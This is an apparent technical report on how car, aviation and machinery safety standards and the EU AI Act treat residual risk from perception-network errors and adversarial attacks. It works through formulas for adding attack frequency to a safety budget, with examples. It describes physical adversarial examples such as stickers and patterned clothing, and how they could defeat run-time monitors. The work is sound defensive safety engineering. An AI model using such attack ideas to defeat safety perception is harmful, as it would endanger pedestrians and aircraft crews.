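The comment period for the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, and the content can still change. Even if it doesn't, "General considerations" in a volume of examples would be a weak basis for requiring a developer to include attacks in a risk estimate.

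### ISO 21448 and the attacker it leaves out

ISO 21448 deals with the hazards of a vehicle that works as designed, which makes it the most relevant car safety standard for a network's wrong outputs. Engineers often call its subject SOTIF, for "safety of the intended functionality". The process runs roughly as follows:

1. The developers specify the function and analyse its risks.
2. For each risk that they cannot accept, they look for triggering conditions, such as low sun or an unusual vehicle.
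3. They change the design if the system responds badly to these conditions.
4. They test the system in the hazardous scenarios they know about.
5. They search for unknown hazardous scenarios and estimate how likely the vehicle is to meet one.
6. They accept the residual risk if it is small enough by their own criteria, and otherwise return to the design.

The standard requires acceptance criteria, but the developer chooses the figure. The standard covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road, and excludes deliberate attacks. Because the exclusion depends on intent, the analysis should include a sticker that someone puts on a stop sign to advertise a band, but not an identical sticker put there to make cars run the sign.

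Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, show what this means for a complete safety case. SMIRK is an open-source emergency braking system that exists only in a simulator. A radar detects objects ahead, and when the car is less than four seconds from a collision, a neural network checks the camera image to decide whether the object is a pedestrian. The safety case contains 34 pieces of evidence and sets numerical requirements for the network, including these:

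- It identifies pedestrians within 80 metres with an accuracy of 93%.
- It misses no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres.
- It produces no more than 0.1% false detections per image within 80 metres.
- In 99% of sequences of five images, it misses no pedestrian within 80 metres in more than one image.

If errors are independent, the last requirement is the strictest on misses. A network that missed 7% of pedestrians at all distances would violate it in about 4% of sequences, and would have to cut its miss rate to about 3.3% to comply. Setting a requirement for sequences is sensible, but Borg and colleagues adapted the figures from earlier work on pedestrian detection rather than deriving them from an accepted rate of collisions. Meeting the figures therefore does not show that a particular residual risk is acceptable.

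The SMIRK safety case has no requirement that covers attacks. Borg and colleagues give security a low priority, with the explanation "Not included in the SOTIF scope, thus not prioritized". This is a fair reading of the SOTIF standard, ISO 21448, and they say that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle. But a carmaker could follow the same reasoning for a real system and produce a complete ISO 21448 safety case without considering adversarial attacks such as a patterned T-shirt.

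One of SMIRK's safety measures might even help an attacker. A run-time monitor rejects images unlike the training data, so that the car does not brake for a traffic cone or an animal that the network mistakes for a person. The developers had good reason to worry about such braking, since the driver can do almost nothing about it. But if clothing makes a real pedestrian look unlike the training data, the monitor could reject a correct detection and the car would not brake. Borg and colleagues' process did not require them to look for attacks that exploit this weakness, so they could have found it only by accident.

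ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI in road vehicles. It covers unsafe behaviour caused by inadequate outputs from an AI component, as well as by systematic errors and hardware faults. Developers therefore have to address the network's outputs in their safety argument, which closes the gap left by the hardware figures, at least for accidental errors. It does not set a universal error rate.

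### Security standards and the work of coordination

ISO/SAE 21434 covers attacks, which ISO 21448 leaves out. It requires a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) and a decision about each risk. If a manufacturer retains a risk based on an assumption, it has to state that assumption and monitor it. Manufacturers cannot skip this work in the EU, because UN Regulation No. 155 makes a cybersecurity management system a condition for approving new cars.

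Car safety and security standards share a scale for injury but not for likelihood. ISO/SAE 21434, the security standard, uses the injury levels from ISO 26262, the safety standard, so safety and security engineers can agree that a collision with a pedestrian is "severe". But safety engineers measure likelihood in failures per hour, while security engineers rate the feasibility of an attack.

Guidance on coordinating safety and security mostly concerns the exchange of information. ISO 26262 requires organisations to maintain communication between their safety and cybersecurity teams. IEC TR 63069, a technical report on using safety and security standards together, advises engineers to put the safety system inside a "security environment", where effective countermeasures keep attackers away and the safety analysis can treat the system as protected. This works well for a controller behind a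 locked door and a firewall, but badly for a camera that has to capture whatever is on the road. An attacker can place a printed pattern in the camera's view without getting past any countermeasure.

Aviation has a similar difficulty. In its guidance on machine learning, EASA asks applicants to identify security risks that affect safety, including threats specific to machine learning, and to check that their countermeasures work. In November 2025, the agency made its first proposal for formal specifications on trustworthy AI. But the established rules on aircraft security concern unauthorised electronic interactions, which are defined to exclude physical attacks. The rules therefore clearly cover someone who alters the software between the camera and the network, but probably not someone who puts a sticker on a No Entry sign at an airport.

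### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act addresses both residual risk and adversarial attacks. On residual risk, the European Commission's *Article 9* requires providers of high-risk AI systems to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, control those they cannot eliminate, and inform users. Afterwards, the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk must be "judged to be acceptable". The article gives no figure for acceptable risk, but it requires providers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they have defined beforehand.

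Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components and adversarial examples. No other law or safety standard described so far explicitly requires manufacturers to address adversarial examples.

Together, the two articles support including attacks in the residual risk. The overall risk in Article 9 has no exception for deliberate harm. However, the Act does not specify how to combine the two articles, and a provider could satisfy the wording by judging separately that its defences are adequate.

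Neither article applies directly to most equipment that relies on perception networks. Annex I of the Act divides product laws into two sections. Products under Section A, such as lifts and medical devices, must meet the high-risk requirements directly. Section B covers cars, trains and aircraft, and the EU must work the requirements into each sector's own rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), called the Digital Omnibus on AI by politicians, moved machinery from Section A to Section B. Under the amended law, future aviation rules on AI safety components must take the high-risk requirements "into account", which is a weaker obligation than having to meet them.

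The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk requirements, mainly because standards and national authorities were not ready. The main dates are now as follows.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk requirements for uses that the AI Act lists, such as safety components in managing road traffic |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk requirements for AI safety components in Section A products |
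| 2 August 2028 at the latest | Equivalent requirements for machinery, within the Machinery Regulation |

By August 2027, the European Commission has to specify where existing laws for Section A products already give equivalent protection, and it may limit how Articles 9 and 15 apply in those cases.

The European Union also changed the definition of a safety component. A component fulfils a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software that only assists users or improves efficiency does not. But the definition also includes any component whose failure endangers people, so a provider cannot exclude an obstacle detector just by calling it a convenience feature.

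Systems already on sale get a more generous exemption. A provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a model before the high-risk requirements start to apply can keep selling identical units without meeting the requirements until it significantly changes the design. (Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.) This suits a lift door sensor whose behaviour stays the same, but attacks on a neural network can improve even if its design doesn't change. A provider might also hesitate to replace a vulnerable network if the replacement counted as a significant change, because the system would then have to meet all the requirements.

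### Machinery

The Machinery Regulation will apply to equipment such as a robot arm with a camera that detects people. It requires control systems to withstand, where appropriate, reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties that lead to a hazardous situation. Because this is a safety requirement, a manufacturer cannot leave it entirely to a separate security assessment. The regulation also requires an outside body to assess safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. Manufacturers may dispute whether that phrase covers a network whose weights stay fixed after training.

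The Commission has to add more detailed rules that reflect the AI Act's high-risk requirements, including those on risk management and cybersecurity, and make them apply by 2 August 2028. For about 18 months, manufacturers may therefore have to meet the general clause on malicious attempts without AI-specific rules. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article from a French organisation for occupational safety, points out that the effect of the change depends on what the Commission writes. If the Commission copies only the AI Act's duty to judge residual risk acceptable, machine builders will know no more about what attack rate is acceptable than they do now.

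### The draft European standards

Harmonised standards are meant to turn these general duties into requirements an engineer can check. Once the Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a product that meets it is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the law. The first such standard for high-risk AI covers quality management, and the Commission announced its listing on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The standards that matter most for residual risk and adversarial attacks went out for comment as drafts in 2026.

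CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft from the two European standards bodies, supports Article 9. Providers must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, apply them to each residual risk, and evaluate the overall residual risk. The draft explicitly does not specify acceptable levels of risk, so two manufacturers of the same kind of machine could both comply while accepting risks that differ by a factor of 100, provided each could justify its criteria by the state of the art.

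The draft defines risk in the usual way, so in principle it can cover attacks as well as accidents. It also notes that reasonably foreseeable misuse can be intentional. But misuse means using the system in a way its provider did not intend, and someone who leaves a patterned trailer beside a road is not using the car. A provider that considered only misuse by its customers would overlook that person.

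The companion draft, *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), supports Article 15 and covers that attacker. It has sections on preventing, detecting and responding to adversarial attacks, and on testing the system against them. The tests have to take into account what the attacker knows about the network. The draft's definition of an adversarial example refers to a "small perturbation", which would fit a few altered pixels better than a specially shaped object on the road. But it defines model evasion, the wider category, by its effect on the system and sets no limit on the size of the perturbation.

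This draft also provides the clearest link between security and safety. It offers its findings for use in the overall risk management process and doesn't set up a separate one. Security specialists would therefore pass their results to the people who judge the residual risk. The draft defines cybersecurity risk by the probability of an incident and the size of the loss, so the safety team could reasonably ask for a probability and not just a feasibility rating. But the introduction says only that the overall process "can" consider these findings, and that no provider can eliminate every risk. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, providers may use another if they justify it.

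Neither draft is likely to become much more specific soon. The German standards body, DIN, took comments on the risk management draft until 11 November 2026 (DIN, *AI Risk Management*, 2026) and on the cybersecurity draft until 15 July. To speed up the work, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that an AI standard can skip its final vote if the first consultation goes well. Comments from that consultation are then held for the next version. If an engineer objected that the drafts fail to connect attack probabilities with residual risk, the standard might therefore still be published unchanged.

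### The gap between the two assessments

A carmaker can follow all the relevant standards without calculating the total probability that its car will hit someone. The hardware team shows that random failures stay below the ASIL limit. The SOTIF team shows that accidental perception errors meet its acceptance criteria. The security team rates the patterned trailer as a medium risk and retains it. Each team can report an acceptable residual risk, but nobody has to add the three together, and the security team's risk rating is not a rate that could be added to the others.

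The gap is widest for physical adversarial examples. ISO 21448 excludes them when someone places them deliberately, and the concept of a protected security environment does not fit them. The AI Act mentions them and requires the overall risk to be acceptable. However, it applies to cars, trains, aircraft and machines only through sector rules, most of which do not exist yet. Until they do, a developer who wants a single figure for residual risk must choose an attack frequency, an attack success probability and a share of the safety target without an official value for any of them.

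## Combining accidental errors and attacks in one risk budget

Developers who must choose these values themselves can handle attacks in four ways. They can add a term for attacks to the risk total, require the system to stay safe even when attacked, leave attacks to a separate security assessment, or report how frequent attacks would have to be for the system to miss its safety target.

The airport sign detector can serve as an example for all four. Pai's budget allows the system to miss a sign in at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ of taxi operations. Each operation here includes one approach to a sign, and the system needs six detections in 12 images. If the network misses 10% of images and its errors are independent, the system accidentally misses the sign in 5 × 10⁻⁵ of operations, which uses a quarter of the budget. Pai's example doesn't include an attack, but suppose that someone puts a sticker on the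 sign that makes the network miss it in 90% of images. The system then misses the sign in 99.95% of attacked operations.

### Adding a term for attacks

The most direct approach treats attacks as one more cause of the dangerous event:

total = (1 − f) × A + f × S

A is the probability of an accidental miss, f is the share of taxi operations that someone attacks, and S is the probability that an attack succeeds. Because f is small, the total risk is approximately A + f × S. With S close to 1, the total stays within the budget only if f is below 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, or about one taxi operation in 6,700.

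A weaker attack leaves more room, because the vote over 12 images removes many of the misses.

| Images missed under attack | Attack success probability | Attacks the budget allows |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.039 | 1 operation in 260 |
| 50% | 0.39 | 1 in 2,600 |
| 70% | 0.88 | 1 in 5,900 |
| 90% | 0.9995 | 1 in 6,700 |

The vote helps only if the misses under attack are independent. If the sticker in the first row hides the sign completely on three approaches in ten and has no effect on the others, S is 0.3, and the budget allows only one attack in 2,000 operations.

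A similar sum works for road vehicles. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) multiplies the rate of a scenario, such as a slower vehicle cutting in, by the probabilities of hazardous behaviour, a collision and an injury. An attack could be treated as another scenario with its own rate.

*Advancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Dai and Kantarci, 2025) includes cyberattacks in a fault tree for an automated car that may have at most 100 collisions per billion hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. Cyberattacks are allotted 5.28 of the 100, close to the 6.46 for failing to detect an existing object. However, Dai and Kantarci assigned the starting rates at random so that they added up to the limit, and their later Bayesian calculation used no data on attacks. They found that perception contributes most to the risk, with 46 of the 100, but this mainly reflects the structure of their tree, in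 which eight of the 18 events that can cause a collision alone (44%) belong to perception.

Dai and Kantarci present their rates as design targets. A manufacturer can design a brake to meet such a target, but it has little control over how often people attack its cars. The formula for the total is correct, but the accuracy of its result depends on f, and nobody has a reliable value for f.

### Assuming that the attack happens

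Developers can avoid estimating f by setting a limit for operations under attack:

highest P(dangerous event, given attack a) over all attacks a considered ≤ limit

Klemenc and Trittenbach (2023), in *Selecting Models based on the Risk of Damage Caused by Adversarial Attacks*, estimate such a probability by multiplying the probability that an attack succeeds by the probability that a successful attack goes undetected. To simulate the attacker, they run several attack algorithms on each image and keep the smallest change that works, because they assume smaller changes are harder to notice.

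On 200 CIFAR-10 images, this gave 0.76 for an ordinary network and 0.33 to 0.44 for three networks trained to resist attacks. Klemenc and Trittenbach had no real detector, so they derived the chance of detection from the average vulnerability of the four networks. The values can therefore rank these four networks but are not probabilities of damage in operation. The ranking is still useful because the usual measure depends on an arbitrary limit on the permitted change, and two of the resistant networks swapped places under that measure when the limit rose from 2/255 to 8/255.

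The sign detector fails this kind of test. If the limit under attack is the ordinary 2 × 10⁻⁴, the system exceeds it by a factor of 5,000. To pass, the network could miss at most 12.4% of images with the sticker in place. A second safeguard could help, such as an airport map that warns the crew when the aircraft is close to a restricted area. If the map failed in one attacked operation in 100, the system would still exceed the limit by a factor of 50.

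The developers could choose a looser limit on the failure probability under attack, such as 1%, but meeting the overall target would then depend again on how often attacks occur. If the map also covers 99% of accidental misses, a 1% limit is compatible with the target only if fewer than one operation in 50 is attacked.

They also have to decide which attacks to consider. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) defines a model's robustness as 1 minus the risk from the worst attack, with risk scaled between 0 and 1. For a sign detector, the worst attack is to remove the sign, which defeats every camera and the crew. The requirement makes sense only for a stated set of attacks, and a developer can make it easier to meet by leaving out attacks that are hard to defend against.

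### Keeping attacks out of the number

Current standards mostly require accidental misses to stay below the safety target and, separately, the security rating to be acceptable. For the sign detector, the safety team reports an accidental miss rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, which meets the target. The security team might rate the sticker attack as a medium risk and retain that risk. If people then attack one taxi operation in 1,000, the system misses a sign in about 1.05 × 10⁻³ of operations, five times the target, although each assessment is valid by its own criteria.

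There are good reasons to keep accidental errors and attacks separate. *Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes* (2024) warns that merging safety and security measures into one number hides the differences between them. It proposes a Pareto analysis, which lists the attacks that no other attack beats on both cost and effect. For example, the list would include both a 10-euro sticker that hides half of all signs and a 10,000-euro laser that hides them all. Developers can then see how much an attacker gains by spending more, without guessing how many attackers there are.

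Khlaaf treats security threats as a type of hazard and recommends that threat analysis feed into a wider safety assessment, but warns that threat scores are subjective. *FRAME* (2025) makes the scores less subjective by combining feasibility and impact with measured attack success rates. This ranks attacks better, but the scores still have no unit that would let a safety engineer add them to a failure rate.

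A safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough, can link the two assessments in words. *Security-Informed Safety*, by Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud, examines how security affects an existing safety case. In the braking example, the claim that the system misses a sign in fewer than 2 × 10⁻⁴ of operations would need a supporting claim that almost nobody alters the signs, backed by evidence such as inspection records. The University of York notes that developers of current autonomous vehicles generally do not explicitly address security-informed safety.

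### Reporting the frequency at which the target fails

If nobody knows f, the developers can solve the formula for it:

highest tolerable f = (T − A) / (S − A)

T is the safety target. Engineers can enter ranges for A and S and report the resulting range for f. The table uses two levels of attack success and three assumptions about how strongly accidental misses of the same sign are correlated.

| Correlation between images | Accidental misses | Tolerable attacks if all succeed | Tolerable attacks if one in ten succeeds |
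|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 operation in 6,700 | 1 in 670 |
| 0.01 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 in 52,000 | 1 in 5,200 |
| 0.05 | 2.2 × 10⁻³ | None | None |

A small error in the accidental part can therefore matter as much as a large error in the attack success probability. With a correlation of 0.05, the system misses its target even if nobody attacks it.

The developers also have to count attacks in the same unit as the target. If 200 aircraft pass an altered sign before someone removes the sticker, one act of vandalism counts as 200 attacked operations. The budget then allows one such sticker in about 1.3 million taxi operations.

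With this approach, someone still has to judge whether the real frequency of attacks is below the limit before concluding that the system meets its target. But that is easier than estimating the frequency exactly, and an airport can collect evidence for it. If inspectors checked the signs in 20,000 randomly chosen operations and found no alterations, they could say with 95% confidence that attacks were rarer than one in 6,700 operations during that period. The limit also gives the operator a clear point at which to act if attacks become more common.

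### A monitor that catches some of the attacks

If a run-time monitor catches a share c of the successful attacks and warns the crew in time, the attack term becomes f × S × (1 − c). A monitor that catches 90% of the sticker attacks raises the tolerable frequency from one in 6,700 to about one in 670, while one that catches 10% raises it only to one in 6,000.

The share of attacks that the monitor catches has to be calculated from successful attacks only, as in Klemenc and Trittenbach's formula. Suppose testers try 1,000 stickers, of which 500 hide the sign. The monitor flags 900 stickers, including all 500 that failed to hide it. It has caught 90% of all the stickers but only 80% of the dangerous ones (400 of 500). The 100 it missed leave an attack success probability of 0.1, twice the 0.05 that the developers would get by multiplying the overall success rate by the overall miss rate (0.5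 × 0.1).

### One method that works on the whole fleet

The formulas give averages, which do not show whether failures are spread out or clustered. Suppose 1,000 aircraft use the same network and each makes 1,000 taxi operations a year. In one scenario, unrelated people attack 100 operations a year. In the other, someone publishes an effective sticker design once every ten years on average, and people use it in 1,000 operations within a week. If every attack succeeds, both scenarios cause an average of 100 missed signs a year and stay within the budget.

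| | Unrelated attacks | One published method |
|---|---|---|
| Average successful attacks per year | 100 | 100 |
| Standard deviation per year | 10 | 300 |
| Chance of five years without an attack | Practically zero | 59% |
| Signs missed in the worst week | A few | About 1,000 |

In the bad week, the system misses the sign in about 5% of all taxi operations, 260 times the target. A few years without a wave of attacks provide little reassurance, because they are likely even if the attack method eventually appears. Such a wave is a common-cause failure across the fleet.

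In the second scenario, the number of misses depends on how quickly the operator responds. If, within a day, the airline can switch off the detector and tell crews to watch for signs themselves, misses fall from 1,000 to about 140, and the long-run average falls to 14 a year. A safety target expressed only as an average does not distinguish rare waves of failures from scattered ones. The EU's stricter railway limit for failures that could kill many people does not solve this, because it applies to a single failure of one function, not to a wave of similar failures.

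### Attack trees joined to fault trees

Larger systems have too many possible causes of failure to combine in a one-line calculation. An attack tree breaks an attacker's goal into steps, just as a fault tree breaks an accident into causes. Engineers can attach an attack tree to a fault tree at any event that an attacker could also cause.

*Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (Pekaric, Groner and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a drone that may crash into a person. The crash can result from a damaged rotor (probability 0.7), a miscalculation (0.2) or the loss of control messages. An attacker can cause that loss by identifying the receiving components (0.1) and flooding them with traffic (0.8), which gives the attack a probability of 0.08. If the causes are independent, the attack raises the crash probability from 0.76 to 0.78. The figures are deliberately simple and were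 not measured on a real drone.

Their software builds the attack trees automatically from databases of known software vulnerabilities. It takes the likelihood of each attack from a scoring system that estimates the probability that someone will exploit a vulnerability within a year of its publication. This is a reasonable source for flaws in software libraries, but the databases do not cover attacks such as a sticker on a particular sign. The scores also count exploitation anywhere in the world, so they do not measure how often one drone will be attacked.

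The software's output for the drone also treats the rotor's probability of 0.7 as a failure rate of 0.7, which would give a probability of only about 50% over one unit of time. Pekaric and colleagues say they are interested in how the result changes over time, not in its absolute value. Their method can indicate that a drone has become more vulnerable after an update, but it cannot show that the drone meets a safety target.

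Other joint methods have similar gaps. *Model-based Joint Analysis of Safety and Security* (2021) compares 14 of them and finds no large case studies. *Safety and Security Risk Mitigation in Satellite Missions via Attack-Fault-Defense Trees* (2025) adds countermeasures to the trees so that engineers can compare defences. The method still needs values for the attacks.

### A car's perception and safety monitor under attack

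Kosari, Popov and Roy (2023), in *Modelling Safety of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles (CAVs) under Cyber-Attacks*, apply a joint model to perception. Their simulated car meets about 197 road hazards an hour and initially overlooks 5% of them. Each time it overlooks one, a safety monitor tries to prevent an accident. Attackers try to compromise the car every ten hours on average and succeed half the time. A compromised car takes an average of 10,000 hours to recover. The table shows the probability of an accident within 100 hours.

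| Effect of a successful attack | Published accident probability |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.42% |
| The car overlooks ten times as many hazards | 0.42% |
| Hazards stay overlooked for longer | 0.42% |
| The monitor fails ten times as often on detected hazards | 14% |
| All five effects studied, together | Over 90% |

Kosari and colleagues conclude that the monitor is by far the most critical part and that extra misses hardly matter. The second conclusion is doubtful because they set the multipliers for all effects they were not testing to 0, when 1 would have left those parts of the model unchanged. A successful attack therefore seems to have removed the other routes to an accident from the model, which would explain why the baseline probability rises only from 0.42% after 100 hours to 0.46% after 1,100. Their inputs imply a probability of about 2% after 100 hours without attacks,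 so the weakened monitor makes an accident roughly seven times as likely. The published results cannot show how much the extra misses matter.

The model also spreads the extra misses over all hazards, most of which go away by themselves within seconds. An attacker who hides a parked trailer chooses a hazard that stays where it is, so missing it is much more likely to end in a crash than the average miss in the model.

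Kosari and colleagues are right that an attacker may exploit several weaknesses at once. Safety engineers often analyse one failure at a time because independent faults rarely coincide. But someone who has broken into a car can disable the monitor and impair perception at the same time. Adding up the separate effects would then underestimate the risk.

Kosari and colleagues acknowledge that their attack rate and success probability have no empirical basis. With their values, attackers compromise 99% of cars within 100 hours. If attackers tried only once in 100,000 hours, the share would be 0.05%, and attacks could add at most 0.05 percentage points to the accident probability. Kosari and colleagues suggest setting bounds on the two values and testing how the result changes. Their model would then be a more detailed way to calculate the highest tolerable f.

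### What hardening the network costs

Developers can also lower S by training the network to resist attacks. Pavlitska and colleagues recommend adversarial training, among other measures, against a sticker that makes a network detect an empty road. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) tests this and other defences on OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system already in use, and finds that they have both strengths and limitations.

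Such training often makes a network less accurate on ordinary images. In the experiments by Dong and colleagues, the adversarially trained network made nearly twice as many errors as the ordinary one. If the sign detector's error rate rose in the same proportion, it would miss the sign in about 19% of images. Even without an attack, the system would then miss a sign in 2.9 × 10⁻³ of taxi operations, which is 14 times the budget.

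Even a much smaller loss can outweigh the benefit. The table compares the original network with hardened versions, using invented values and assuming independent errors.

| Ordinary images missed | Accidental misses per operation | Attack success probability | Tolerable attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (original) | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 1 operation in 6,700 |
| 11% | 9.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.5 | 1 in 4,700 |
| 12% | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.5 | 1 in 14,000 |
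| 12% | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.1 | 1 in 2,700 |
| 13% | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ | Any | None |

The vote over 12 images magnifies small changes in accuracy. When the share of missed images rises from 10% to 12%, accidental misses of the sign more than triple. Hardening that causes this rise is worthwhile only if it also cuts the attack success probability to below about a quarter. If it only halves the probability, the hardened system has fewer total misses only when people attack more than one operation in 4,400, and at that frequency both versions exceed the budget.

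Developers can avoid this trade-off by running the hardened network beside the original and warning the crew if either one confirms a sign. Accidental misses then cannot exceed the original 5.0 × 10⁻⁵, and an attack has to defeat both networks. If the hardened network resists half of the attacks, the system can tolerate a rate of at least one attack in 3,300 operations. Warning the crew when only one network confirms a sign also produces more false alarms.
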